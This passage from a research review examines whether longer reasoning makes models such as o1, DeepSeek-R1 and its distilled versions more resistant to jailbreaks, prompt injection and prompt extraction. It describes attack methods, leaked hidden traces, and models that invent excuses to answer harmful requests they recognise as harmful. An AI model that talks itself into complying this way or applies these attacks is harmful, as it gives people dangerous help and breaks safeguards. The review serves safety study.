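They show experimentally that longer thinking helps with the fourth condition and make no claim about the others. Deliberative alignment gave the o1 models the knowledge needed for the third condition. DeepSeek doesn't report teaching R1 the text of any rules, though R1 may have learned to recognize some violations from its safety reward. If that knowledge is incomplete, R1 has less of it to apply when it thinks for longer.

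Attackers can also interfere with a model's thinking. Zaremba and colleagues found one attack that made o1-mini easier to jailbreak by making it think much less. The attack worked less well on o1-preview. They also suggest that an attacker could make a model spend its thinking on something irrelevant. Developers can watch for unusually short traces, but a long trace is not a sign of safety. Except at the lowest thinking level, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of responses with the most thinking than on a typical response at the same level.

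This last result is a reason for caution about studies that only observe how long models think. Jiang and colleagues found that unsafe responses tended to be longer than safe ones, but a harmful answer with detailed instructions is longer than a refusal anyway. *D-REX* (2025), a benchmark for deceptive reasoning, compared several models and found that those with longer traces were jailbroken more often. It also divided each model's responses into five groups by trace length, and within models the pattern disappeared. The correlation across models probably reflects other differences between them. Experiments that set the amount of thinking in advance avoid much of this problem.

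### Distilled R1 models with their thinking removed

Open weights let researchers control the trace directly, which they can't do with o1. Jiang and colleagues tested the six distilled R1 models after altering the trace in three ways. In ZeroThink, they gave the model an empty trace, so it had to answer at once. In LessThink, they supplied a one-sentence trace stating that the request needed little thought. In MoreThink, they made the model continue whenever it tried to finish its trace, until they had done this ten times or the trace had reached 10,000 tokens.

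The table gives safety rates, so higher is better. The "Normal" column repeats the scores from the comparison of 12 models.

| Model and test | No thinking | One sentence | Normal | Extra thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain StrongREJECT questions** | | | | |
| R1-1.5B | 95.2% | 71.2% | 19.2% | 31.0% |
| R1-7B | 99.7% | 94.2% | 36.4% | 42.2% |
| R1-8B | 99.7% | 98.1% | 46.6% | 61.3% |
| R1-14B | 99.7% | 99.4% | 42.8% | 73.2% |
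| R1-32B | 99.7% | 99.7% | 50.5% | 76.4% |
| R1-70B | 99.7% | 99.7% | 55.3% | 86.9% |
| **WildJailbreak** | | | | |
| R1-1.5B | 92.8% | 68.4% | 48.8% | 61.2% |
| R1-7B | 89.2% | 64.0% | 49.6% | 52.0% |
| R1-8B | 96.8% | 70.8% | 48.8% | 52.0% |
| R1-14B | 97.6% | 81.2% | 54.8% | 57.6% |
| R1-32B | 98.8% | 92.4% | 57.2% | 58.8% |
| R1-70B | 98.8% | 94.8% | 67.2% | 73.6% |

Every model was safest with no thinking and least safe with its normal amount. When R1-7B could not think, its safety rate rose from 36.4% to 99.7% on plain questions and from 49.6% to 89.2% on jailbreaks.

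Extra thinking helped too, but by much less. On plain questions, it raised the safety rate by an average of 20 points, and by 26 to 32 points for the three largest models. On jailbreaks, the average gain was five points. Four of the six models gained about three points or less, a gain that could be due to chance with 250 prompts.

These results are consistent with OpenAI's. The distilled models were also safer with extra thinking than with their normal amount, so the direction of the effect is the same where the two experiments overlap. OpenAI compared different amounts of thinking but never tested o1 with none, so its study can't show whether o1 would be more or less safe if it answered at once.

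#### Are the answers without thinking real refusals?

Part of the improvement comes from how Jiang and colleagues scored the responses. They used Llama-Guard to score the trace and the answer together, so removing the trace also removed one of the two places where harmful material could appear. They also judged traces and answers separately, combining the results for R1 and the distilled models. With normal thinking, 36.5% of answers to plain questions were unsafe, while 58.9% of responses had an unsafe trace, an unsafe answer or both. For jailbreaks the figures were 43% and 51%. Ignoring the trace would therefore remove more than a third of the failures on plain questions but only about a sixth of those on jailbreaks. With no thinking, no model failed on more than 11% of the jailbreaks, so the answers themselves must have become safer.

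Safer answers are not necessarily refusals. Llama-Guard classifies responses only by whether they are safe, so a confused or useless answer counts as safe, and a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. Jiang and colleagues infer that the models have a strong safety "instinct", but they did not count refusals or test harmless requests in the no-thinking condition.

R1-7B's safe responses to plain questions are more likely to be refusals than useless answers. It responded safely to all but about one of the 310, and a model with seven billion parameters can usually write a relevant answer to a simple question without thinking first. Refusals would be surprising, because R1-7B started from a mathematics model without chat training, but some of DeepSeek's general fine-tuning examples may have had refusals and no trace. An empty trace would then make the prompt resemble those examples.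 The responses to jailbreaks are harder to classify, since the prompts may simply confuse a small model that can't think first. Scoring the same answers with StrongREJECT's rubric would help separate refusals from useless answers.

A study of newer models makes it less likely that the effect is merely a loss of ability. Alibaba's later Qwen3 models, like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, can run with thinking on or off. In *The Cost of Thinking*, Yang (2025) tested four jailbreak methods on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. Attacks succeeded more often with thinking on in 29 of 32 comparisons. For one method, Yang reports nearly identical figures on both benchmarks, which suggests a copying error, but the pattern is just as strong without those figures. On the largest model, the most effective attack succeeded 23% of the time with thinking off and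 40% with it on. Yang writes that the models usually refused when thinking was off.

Yang also read the traces of successful attacks. The models had often recognized that a request was harmful or illegal and then justified answering it as educational. In another experiment, Yang started the trace with a sentence in which the model sets out to check whether the request is safe. This reduced the same attack's success rate on the largest model from 40% to zero, so the content of the trace can matter more than its length. The added sentence may also have made the model refuse harmless requests, which the attack success rate doesn't measure.

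*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) offers a reason why length matters so little in the distilled models. For some prompts, the first sentence of R1-8B's trace determined whether the model refused, even when the alternative openings meant almost the same thing. R1-7B behaved similarly. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, the decision developed more gradually over the trace. Longer thinking can help more in that case, because thousands of extra tokens will seldom change an outcome that the first sentence has effectively settled.

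Thinking can also weaken jailbreak resistance in models with much more safety training than the distilled ones. When OpenAI compared Claude models with o3 and o4-mini, Claude resisted one kind of jailbreak better with reasoning off than with it on. That was a single scenario, so it doesn't show that Claude is generally safer without thinking.

### Open models on a fixed thinking budget

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest attempt to repeat OpenAI's experiment outside the company. The researchers tested 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, including two distilled R1 models, QwQ-32B and several Qwen3 models. They gave each model a thinking budget of between 100 and 16,000 tokens, making it answer at once when it reached the budget and keep thinking if it tried to stop early.

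They used three kinds of attack. Prompt injection hides instructions in material the model is processing. Prompt extraction tries to make the model reveal a secret from its instructions. The third kind was 450 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench suite, without jailbreaks. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the model refused these requests, so a useless answer did not count as a success for the model, although it could in Jiang and colleagues' test.

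Longer thinking made models' final answers more resistant to the first two kinds of attack. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the injected instructions with 100 tokens of thinking and about 75% with 16,000. It kept the secret about 60% of the time with the smaller budget and 80% with the larger one. Longer thinking hardly changed how often models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every budget.

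Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too ambiguous for longer thinking to help. Their prompts support another explanation, which is that the model had no written rule to reason about. The prompts in the injection and extraction tests stated the rule the model had to follow, but those in the harmful-request test contained only the request, so the model had to rely on whatever rules it had learned in training. This is what one would expect from Zaremba and colleagues' third condition. It also fits the difference between o1, which learned its rules as text, and the open models, most of which did not, as far as their developers report. Giving the open models a written safety policy along with the harmful requests would show which explanation is right.

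#### What happens when the trace is visible

The results reversed when Wu and colleagues judged only the traces. For the 14-billion-parameter distilled R1 model, the share of traces free of injected instructions fell from about 90% with 100 tokens to below 20% with 16,000. Its success at keeping secrets out of the trace fell by about 60%. For harmful requests, the models' scores fell by 20% to 40%.

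The argument behind this is simple. Suppose that each new token in the trace has at least a small chance $p$ of revealing something harmful, whatever came before it. The chance that a trace of $L$ tokens reveals something harmful is then at least

$$1 - (1 - p)^L.$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Later text can't remove what the trace has already revealed. But assuming a constant minimum risk is unrealistic for a model that has firmly decided to refuse, since the rest of its trace may carry almost no risk. That may be why the decline was smaller for harmful requests than for the other attacks.

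The harm from unsafe content in a reasoning trace depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who plants instructions in a document usually cares only about the final output, so it does little damage if those instructions appear in the trace. But someone who wants a secret, or directions for doing something harmful, can copy them from the trace even if the final answer is a refusal. R1 and QwQ show their traces, so longer thinking carries a risk for them that o1 largely avoids by hiding its own. Hidden traces can still leak. Wu and colleagues cite a public contest in which participants exposed the hidden reasoning of o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

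Hidden traces can also cause harm if a model can act while it thinks. In a simulated test, Wu and colleagues let models call outside programs from the trace. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning avoided every unsafe call with 100 tokens of thinking but only about 87% of them with 8,000.

The decline for harmful requests conflicts with one result from Jiang and colleagues, who also judged the trace but found that extra thinking made the distilled models look safer on plain questions. The difference may come from the judges. In the example Jiang and colleagues print, R1-8B first considered possible ingredients for a weapon, then spent most of its long trace repeating that it should refuse. Llama-Guard may miss a few harmful lines in a response that is mostly reasons to refuse, whereas a judge that checks for any harmful content would count them.

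### Does thinking help robust models the most?

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose a more general explanation in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*. Their "robustness from inference compute hypothesis" is that extra computation at answer time helps more when the components of an attack resemble the model's training data. A model must understand an attacked input well enough to apply its rules to it, and more thinking helps little if the attack prevents that. The hypothesis therefore predicts that models already trained to withstand attacks gain the most from thinking.

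All of the evidence comes from models that read images. The main experiment compared three versions of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures, with no training, a little training, or a great deal of training on attacked images. An algorithm adjusted the pixels of an image step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer, such as calling a ball a cube. The more steps this took, the more robust the model was considered to be. To add computation, the researchers put a statement of the correct answer in the prompt, told the model to trust it over the image, and repeated the statement up to five times.

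| Training on attacked images | Small pixel changes: steps without the statement | With five repeats | Large pixel changes: steps without the statement | With five repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| A little | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| A great deal | Attack failed | Attack failed | 25.4 | 63.2 |

Under the stronger attack, the most robust model gained 38 steps and the others gained fewer than three. The model with a little training gained more from the statement when the pixel changes were small, and so closer to those it had seen in training. That gain of eight steps is uncertain, though, because the standard errors were around seven. The hypothesis predicts this pattern. But repeating a sentence is not the same as thinking, and about two-thirds of the most robust model's gain came from including the statement once.

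McDonald and colleagues also tested reasoning more directly, by having models classify 200 attacked images. Writing out a short chain of thought raised accuracy from 62.0% to 73.0% for the most robust LLaVA and from 56.0% to 65.5% for the next. The untrained version improved from 38.0% to 44.5%, which did not meet the researchers' standard for statistical significance. The comparison between trained and untrained versions is weak, though, because with only 200 images the untrained version's gain of 6.5 points is not clearly different from the second model's 9.5. Two much larger models without special training gained only 5.0 points (72 billion parameters) and 0.5 points (90 billion), which suggests that size alone is not enough.

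The test closest to OpenAI's used InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model that reads images. Thinking for thousands of tokens made it little more robust until McDonald and colleagues retrained its image-processing component on attacked images. After that, longer thinking helped significantly. Although more robust models usually gain the most from longer thinking, some training settings made this one so robust from the start that thinking added little.

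The o1 model that reads images fits the hypothesis. On the same collection of attacked images, OpenAI found that the maximum amount of thinking reduced the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%, a much smaller improvement than on most of its text tasks. OpenAI had not trained the model on such attacks for the experiment.

#### What this predicts for o1 and R1

The hypothesis predicts that longer thinking will help o1 resist text jailbreaks, because its safety training taught it the rules and gave it practice at reasoning about them. OpenAI's StrongREJECT and red-teaming results match this prediction. R1 should benefit less than o1, and its benefit should be larger on plain harmful requests, which its safety training probably covered, than on jailbreaks, which that training may not have included.

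None of these studies varied the full R1's thinking time, so the only evidence comes from its distilled versions. In Jiang and colleagues' test, these models gained on average four times as much from extra thinking on plain questions as on jailbreaks, as the hypothesis predicts. R1-70B, the only distilled model that started from one with chat and safety training, gained the most on plain questions, though it was also the largest. Wu and colleagues' results fit the hypothesis less well, because more thinking did not make their models refuse more plain harmful requests.

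The full R1 had safety training that the distilled models lacked, so it may gain more from thinking than they did. Because its weights are open, researchers could run it on DeepSeek's jailbreak templates with no reasoning trace, a normal trace and a very long one, and judge only the answers. If the hypothesis is right, longer thinking alone would barely reduce R1's 86% unsafe rate on those templates, but it would help more after R1 had been trained on similar jailbreaks.

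## Does learning to reason weaken a model's refusals?

The distilled R1 models were safest when they could not think, so learning to reason may damage a model's ability to refuse. One way to find out is to compare reasoning models with chat models of the same origin, but what the comparison shows depends on whether the reasoning model started from a model that had already learned to refuse. DeepSeek trained R1 separately from the chat model V3, so R1 never had V3's refusals. R1-70B started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model with safety training, so it had refusals that learning to reason could weaken.

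On most sets of plainly worded harmful requests, R1 and R1-70B did worse than their chat counterparts. DeepSeek found R1 far easier to jailbreak than V3, but a study by two University of California campuses and Cisco found it somewhat harder.

### R1 compared with V3

That study, *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested both pairs of models and OpenAI's o3-mini, with GPT-4o as the judge. The largest test set, AirBench, has 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. Three smaller sets cover help with cyberattacks (377 prompts), misuse of a tool that runs code (500) and phishing a simulated victim over chat (200). The jailbreak test used 810 prompts from WildGuard.

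*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* compared R1 and V3 on 200 HarmBench requests, with Llama-Guard as the judge. The researchers sent the requests in plain form and then with jailbreaks that R1 had written. The table gives the share of harmful responses in each test.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain requests** | | |
| DeepSeek's own questions, no filter | 17.6% | 25.2% |
| HarmBench, in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* | 18.0% | 30.0% |
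| AirBench, in Zhou and colleagues | 61.2% | 48.4% |
| Cyberattacks, same study | 85.4% | 92.6% |
| Code-running tool, same study | 17.8% | 50.4% |
| Phishing, same study | 100% | 100% |
| **Jailbreaks** | | |
| DeepSeek's templates, no filter | 36.4% | 85.9% |
| HarmBench with jailbreaks written by R1 | 66.0% | 72.5% |
| WildGuard prompts, in Zhou and colleagues | 84.6% | 73.9% |

R1 did worse than V3 on four of the six plain sets, tied on one, and did better on AirBench, the largest and broadest of them. These results therefore don't show that R1 refuses less in general. The two models also scored almost the same without filters in DeepSeek's test in 50 languages, where V3 got 75.3% of the possible points and R1 got 74.2%.

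R1's weakness seems to be concentrated in certain subjects. On HarmBench, it gave harmful responses to 46.4% of the requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, compared with 3.6% for V3. Those percentages are consistent with 13 failures for R1 and one for V3 out of 28 requests. R1 had 24 more failures than V3 on the whole set, so this category would account for half of the difference. The two models failed equally often on harassment, and both failed at least half the time on misinformation.

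R1's rate was also almost three times V3's for the code-running tool. Part of this gap could come from R1's greater competence, since a model that can't work out how to do a technical task can't help much with it.

R1's unsafe answers may also be more harmful than V3's. Zhou and colleagues used two reward models to rate how helpful each answer was to the person asking, using only AirBench questions on which both models had failed. R1's answers scored higher than V3's, and R1-70B's scored higher than Llama's. Reward models may give higher scores to the longer, more structured answers that reasoning models tend to write, so the ratings could exaggerate the difference. In the phishing test, a grader scored the attacker's social skills from 0 to 5, and R1 averaged 2.89 to V3's 2.17.

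### Why do the jailbreak results conflict?

The three jailbreak tests differ mostly in their results for V3, whose failure rate ranged from 36% to 85%, while R1's stayed between 72% and 86%. V3 looked much safer than R1 only in DeepSeek's test.

The definition of a safe response could explain much of this. V3 refused 8.9% of DeepSeek's jailbreaks and answered another 54.7% with enough caution to count as safe under DeepSeek's rules. If the judge had counted every answer as harmful, even those with cautions, V3's unsafe rate would have been 91% and R1's 98%. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-4o as the judge, but with different instructions. On several of their test suites, a response counted as safe if it contained no information that helped with the harmful request, a test that many answers with cautions would fail.

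Jiang and colleagues' results also suggest that Zhou and colleagues used a strict judge. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, Llama-Guard classified only 37% of R1's responses to similar prompts from WildJailbreak as unsafe, about half the rate Zhou and colleagues reported on WildGuard. Under a strict judge, a chat model that rarely refuses already scores near the unsafe end of the scale, so a reasoning model can't score much worse.

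The choice of prompts might explain why R1 came out ahead, whereas strict judging can only shrink R1's disadvantage. WildGuard's public test set contains only 341 jailbroken harmful prompts. If the 810 prompts came from that set, the other 469 must be plain harmful requests, harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, or a mixture. Zhou and colleagues write in their appendix that the data include harmless prompts of this kind. More than 341 "attacks" succeeded against every model, from about 458 for o3-mini to 685 for V3, so some of the successes can't have been jailbreaks of harmful requests.

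If the judge counted ordinary answers to harmless prompts as successful attacks, an overcautious model would look more robust than it is. On the 250 harmless prompts of XSTest, R1 fully answered 96.0% and V3 98.0%, while R1-70B answered 94.8% and Llama 96.8%. o3-mini, which had the lowest attack success rate on WildGuard (56.6%), also answered the fewest harmless prompts (92.8%). These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they would all make the reasoning models look more robust.

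The paper's figures for R1 don't quite agree either. A table comparing traces with answers gives R1's answers a safety rate of 33.2% on WildGuard, which implies that 66.8% were unsafe, not 73.9%. Both unsafe rates are below V3's, so the reversal holds whichever is right.

R1 may also really resist some jailbreaks better than V3 and others worse. WildGuard's prompts often hide a harmful request in a story or a professional scenario, and reasoning gives the model a chance to detect the request. Zhou and colleagues saw R1 do this in some of its traces. DeepSeek's templates have to fit any question, so they can't disguise a particular request as effectively, and reasoning may help less against them. A model trained intensively to complete tasks may also be more likely to follow a template's instructions.

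The same study's prompt injection test somewhat supports this last idea. When an attacker's instructions appeared directly in the user's message, R1-70B followed them 33.7% of the time and Llama 15.8%. For R1 and V3, the rates were 34.7% and 26.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Both models have open weights, so anyone with enough computing power could find out which explanation is right. They could run V3 and R1 on both DeepSeek's templates and WildGuard's 341 jailbroken prompts, then have both judges score all the answers. This would make it easy to separate the effects of the prompts from those of the judges.

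### Chat models that learned to reason

A model can lose refusals only if it could refuse before it learned to reason. Among DeepSeek's models, R1-70B is the clearest case of such a loss. The figures, all from Zhou and colleagues, are again shares of harmful responses or successful attacks.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B (chat) | R1-70B (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| AirBench | 47.1% | 54.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 72.9% | 77.7% |
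| Code-running tool | 29.6% | 56.8% |
| Phishing | 96.0% | 100% |
| Prompt injection | 25.1% | 39.0% |
| WildGuard prompts | 82.1% | 74.6% |

R1-70B did worse than Llama on all four sets of plain requests, although the difference on cyberattacks is small enough to be due to chance. It did better only on WildGuard, and the doubts about those prompts apply to this comparison too.

Reasoning training weakened other chat models' refusals more. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and reasoning models of the same size on 1,000 harmful questions. The chat model answered 16.7% of them harmfully. s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by fine-tuning the chat model on about 1,000 science, mathematics and puzzle problems with reasoning traces, answered 60.4% harmfully. LIMO, which was trained on different reasoning data, answered 29.5% harmfully. The damage from reasoning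 training can therefore vary widely, even with the same starting model.

Huang and colleagues also list R1-32B, at 50.7%, as a descendant of the same chat model. But DeepSeek says R1-32B started from a model without chat training, so it had no earlier refusals for reasoning training to weaken.

Training can weaken a model's refusals even without harmful examples. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies this effect in Qwen2.5 chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, trained on about 10,000 examples without harmful content. A keyword search flagged 1.5% of the examples, nearly all for mentioning the poison ricin in a science problem.

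Reasoning may not be the cause, though. Earlier research found that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data unrelated to safety can also weaken its refusals, even if the data contain no reasoning traces. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers would need to train two copies of a chat model on the same problems, one with traces and one with only the answers. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* compares its training set with another, but the two differ in content as well as format, so the comparison doesn't show whether reasoning is the cause.

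#### The "12% unsafe" result

*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1 gave unsafe responses to 12% of prompts and o3-mini to 1.2%. The researchers tested the 70-billion-parameter version of R1, which they called DeepSeek-R1 (70b), because their computer could not hold the full model. Their result is widely quoted as one for R1 itself.

The researchers used ASTRAL, a tool that writes harmful prompts automatically, to produce 1,260 prompts, three for each combination of 14 subjects, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques. GPT-3.5 judged the responses, and the researchers checked those it marked as unsafe or could not classify. They confirmed 151 unsafe responses from R1-70B and 15 from a test version of o3-mini. They did not check the responses marked as safe, so both totals could be too low.

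A filter at OpenAI rejected 565 of the prompts, apparently before o3-mini saw them, and the study counted these as safe. R1-70B had no such filter. o3-mini responded unsafely to 2.2% of the 695 prompts that got through. A fair comparison would also need R1-70B's rate on those same prompts, which were probably less blatant than the ones the filter caught.

R1-70B was also less safe than two OpenAI chat models that the team had tested earlier with the same prompts. GPT-4 had 59 unsafe responses and GPT-4o had 79, before any manual check. But the study did not include Llama 3.3, so it can't show whether learning to reason made R1-70B less safe.

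### How a reasoning trace undoes a refusal

The trace often shows where things went wrong. Zhou and colleagues read R1's traces after successful jailbreaks and describe three patterns:

- R1 notices that the request may be harmful but carries on with the task anyway.
- R1 considers safety, but the jailbreak's cover story persuades it that the request is acceptable.
- R1 never considers safety and starts working on the request at once.

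A chat model can fail in the same ways, but its errors are harder to see because it produces no reasoning trace. The study does not report how common each pattern was, so it is unclear whether R1 mostly fails to recognize harm or recognizes it and continues. Other researchers have since measured these frequencies in smaller models.

#### Models that talk themselves into answering

Yong and Bach (2025) found in *Self-Jailbreaking* that reasoning models often supply their own excuse for answering a plainly harmful request, even when the prompt contains no jailbreak. Asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details, for example, a model may assume that the user is a security professional testing a shop's defenses, though the user never said so. It may also assume that the question is hypothetical or that the answer is for a story.

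Researchers tested reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including distilled R1 models and s1.1, on StrongREJECT's 313 questions. The reasoning models gave harmful answers 60% to 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the models they were built from. The judge rated only the final answer, on a scale from 1 to 5, and any answer rated 2 or higher counted as harmful. That threshold is low, but it applied to both groups.

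GPT-5 then searched the traces for sentences in which the model made excuses. Its labels closely matched the researchers' on 250 traces. Depending on the model, 20% to 60% of the harmful answers followed a trace with at least one such sentence. These excuses are therefore common, but for many models most failures must have another cause.

The models could still recognize harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the same questions as safe or unsafe, they answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. More than 85% of the traces with excuses also included a correct statement that the request was harmful or illegal. This suggests that reasoning training left the models able to recognize harm but made them less likely to refuse when they did. That differs from ordinary forgetting, although the study did not compare reasoning data with other fine-tuning data.

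To see how an excuse works, the researchers examined the internal activity of s1.1-7B. They identified one pattern associated with complying and another associated with judging a request to be harmful. At 102 points where the model had written a sentence containing an excuse, they measured both patterns before and after that sentence. They then had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer contained an excuse, and measured both patterns again.

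| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten without an excuse | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Everything before the sentence was the same in both cases, so the excuse must have caused the change. The researchers could also reverse the effect by artificially strengthening the perceived-harm pattern after an excuse, which made the model refuse more often.

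Excuses don't always lead to harmful answers. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with 50 examples of safety reasoning added to its data. The retrained model refused over 95% of the harmful requests, but about 37% of the reasoning traces behind its safe responses still contained an excuse for complying. The model was less inclined to comply in the first place, so an excuse was no longer enough to make it give a harmful answer.

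#### Refusals lost at the end of the trace

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, looked for the point at which a model gives up on refusing. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether it will refuse. If $\mathbf{h}_j$ is the activity at token $j$, the probe's refusal score is

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid \mathbf{h}_j) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_j + b),$$

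where $\mathbf{W}$ and $b$ are learned from examples and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The probe was right more than 95% of the time on examples it had not seen. The researchers then calculated the score at every token of the reasoning trace.

In models that often answered harmful requests, including R1-7B and R1-8B, the score rose early in the trace and stayed about as high as in safer models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, where the model closes its trace and turns to the answer. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff. Safer reasoning models such as Phi-4 and Qwen3-Thinking had little or no cliff.

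The drop depends on a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. R1-7B and R1-8B gave harmful answers to about 32% of the plain requests in JailbreakBench, another attack suite, and disabling 3% of the heads brought the rate below 10%. Yin and colleagues warn that disabling heads can also harm other abilities, because the same parts of a model serve many purposes.

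The refusal cliff seems to conflict with *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, which found that the first sentence of R1-8B's trace often determines whether it will refuse. If one sentence can determine the outcome, the outcome can't still be open at the end of the trace. In one case, the researchers had R1-8B continue 15 times from each of two nearly identical opening sentences. It refused every time after one and complied almost completely after the other, with an average StrongREJECT score of 0.98 out of 1.

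Both results make sense if the probe measures whether the model recognizes harm, not whether it will refuse. The score would then stay high throughout a trace that is already heading toward a harmful answer, and drop when the model starts to write that answer. This would also agree with Yong and Bach, who found that when models comply with a harmful request, they have usually identified it as harmful. But the evidence is limited, since the finding about first sentences comes from a small set of prompts that the researchers chose because R1-8B refused them only some of the time.

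The same opening sentences had similar effects on R1-7B, probably because both models were trained on data from R1. If so, distillation passes on R1's way of starting a reasoning trace and any effect this has on refusals.

### Does the type of reasoning training matter?

Most of these models learned to reason by imitating reasoning traces. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can improve a model's reasoning without making it less safe. A model trained by imitation copies everything in the examples, including the habit of starting work on any request. Reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers, so it may leave unrelated behavior, such as refusing, largely unchanged.

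The argument holds only under certain assumptions, and Yong and Bach found exceptions. Two of the model families they tested, UniReason and Nvidia's Nemotron, had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, yet both produced reasoning that excused harmful requests. Avoiding imitation therefore does not always protect refusals.

R1's training combined imitation and reinforcement learning, so it doesn't help separate their effects on refusals. A better test would train two copies of the same chat model to reason, one by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning, until they solve problems equally well, and then give both the same harmful requests.

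## Can different safety training make the same reasoning model robust?

Researchers can isolate the effect of safety training by retraining copies of one open-weight reasoning model on different safety examples and running the same attacks on each copy. Several groups have done this with the distilled R1 models. Sometimes about an hour of retraining was enough for a model that had failed at least half of the jailbreaks to resist most of them. The experiments give much weaker evidence that a model has to reason about rules to get a high score.

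### Reasoning traces or short answers?

Jiang and colleagues created SafeChain, the training set their paper is named after. They took 50,000 instructions from WildJailbreak's training data, split equally among plain harmful, plain harmless, jailbroken harmful and jailbroken harmless requests. R1-70B generated five responses to each instruction, including reasoning traces. The researchers kept an instruction only if Llama-Guard classified all five responses as safe, then picked one response at random. This left 40,000 examples, about 55% of them with harmless requests.

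For comparison, they paired the same 40,000 instructions with safe responses from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI chat model that answers without a reasoning trace. They fine-tuned R1-7B and R1-8B on each set. The table gives safety rates, so higher is better.

| Model and training data | StrongREJECT questions, no jailbreak | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| R1-7B, no retraining | 36.4% | 49.6% |
| R1-7B, SafeChain (with traces) | 53.4% | 61.2% |
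| R1-7B, short answers from GPT-3.5 | 95.2% | 96.8% |
| R1-8B, no retraining | 46.6% | 48.8% |
| R1-8B, SafeChain (with traces) | 62.3% | 62.8% |
| R1-8B, short answers from GPT-3.5 | 98.1% | 97.2% |

On jailbreaks, both models did about 35 points better after training on the short answers than after training on the traces. But the short answers also cut R1-7B's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 39.3% to 14.5%, while SafeChain left it almost unchanged.

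A high score on WildJailbreak is not evidence that a model reasons about safety. The short answers used to train R1-7B contained no safety reasoning for it to imitate, yet it then scored almost 30 points higher than the best of the 12 reasoning models that Jiang and colleagues had tested on that suite.

The short answers may have worked mainly by teaching the models to skip their reasoning. Skipping the trace without retraining had raised R1-7B's WildJailbreak safety rate to 89.2%. Most of the GPT-3.5 examples were harmless requests with direct answers, so a model trained on them could easily learn to answer everything directly, including programming problems that require reasoning.

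The familiar style of the test can't explain the gap in scores between the two training sets, because both use jailbreaks made by the same method as the test prompts. That probably raised both scores. But SafeChain is a poor test of reasoning about rules, because R1-70B wrote SafeChain's traces without seeing any safety rules and itself failed on a third of the WildJailbreak prompts.

### What should a safety trace contain?

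In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of trace under the same conditions. They combined 200 HarmBench requests with 20 jailbreak templates and collected 1,000 safe responses of each kind. They added 100 harmless prompts, with R1's answers, to each set and retrained three distilled R1 models and Qwen3-14B.

The test used 50 AdvBench requests in three forms: plain, reworded to be persuasive, and rewritten by PAIR, an adaptive attack in which another language model revises the prompt after each failure. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over the three forms.

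| Safety examples | R1-7B | R1-8B | Qwen3-14B | R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 63.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% |
| R1's ordinary traces | 38.0% | 36.0% | 58.0% | 31.3% |
| R1's traces after an instruction to look for risks | 14.7% | 10.7% | 13.3% | 7.3% |
| R1's traces after an instruction to refuse without wavering | 6.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Short traces from GPT-4o | 7.3% | 6.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
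| GPT-4o's checks against a list of eight harms | 4.0% | 7.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Empty trace and a fixed refusal | 63.3% | 34.7% | 1.3% | 26.7% |

Each figure is based on only 150 attacks, so differences of a few points mean little. The long traces, short traces and checklists therefore did about equally well, and all of them did far better than R1's ordinary traces. A trace's content seems to matter much more than its length.

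Safety training on R1's ordinary traces failed even though a safety classifier had approved every trace. The researchers found that in many of them, R1 rejected the core of a harmful request but still considered whether to accept its harmless-looking framing, such as a role the user wanted the model to play. Filtering out unsafe responses raised the share of traces with this pattern from 33% to 66%, because the classifier did not flag it.

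To test whether the pattern did harm, they retrained R1-7B on smaller sets of 250 examples. Removing all other kinds of risky traces made no difference. Removing the wavering traces as well cut the attack success rate from 45% to 21%. SafeChain also used a classifier to select traces from an R1 model, so it may have the same flaw.

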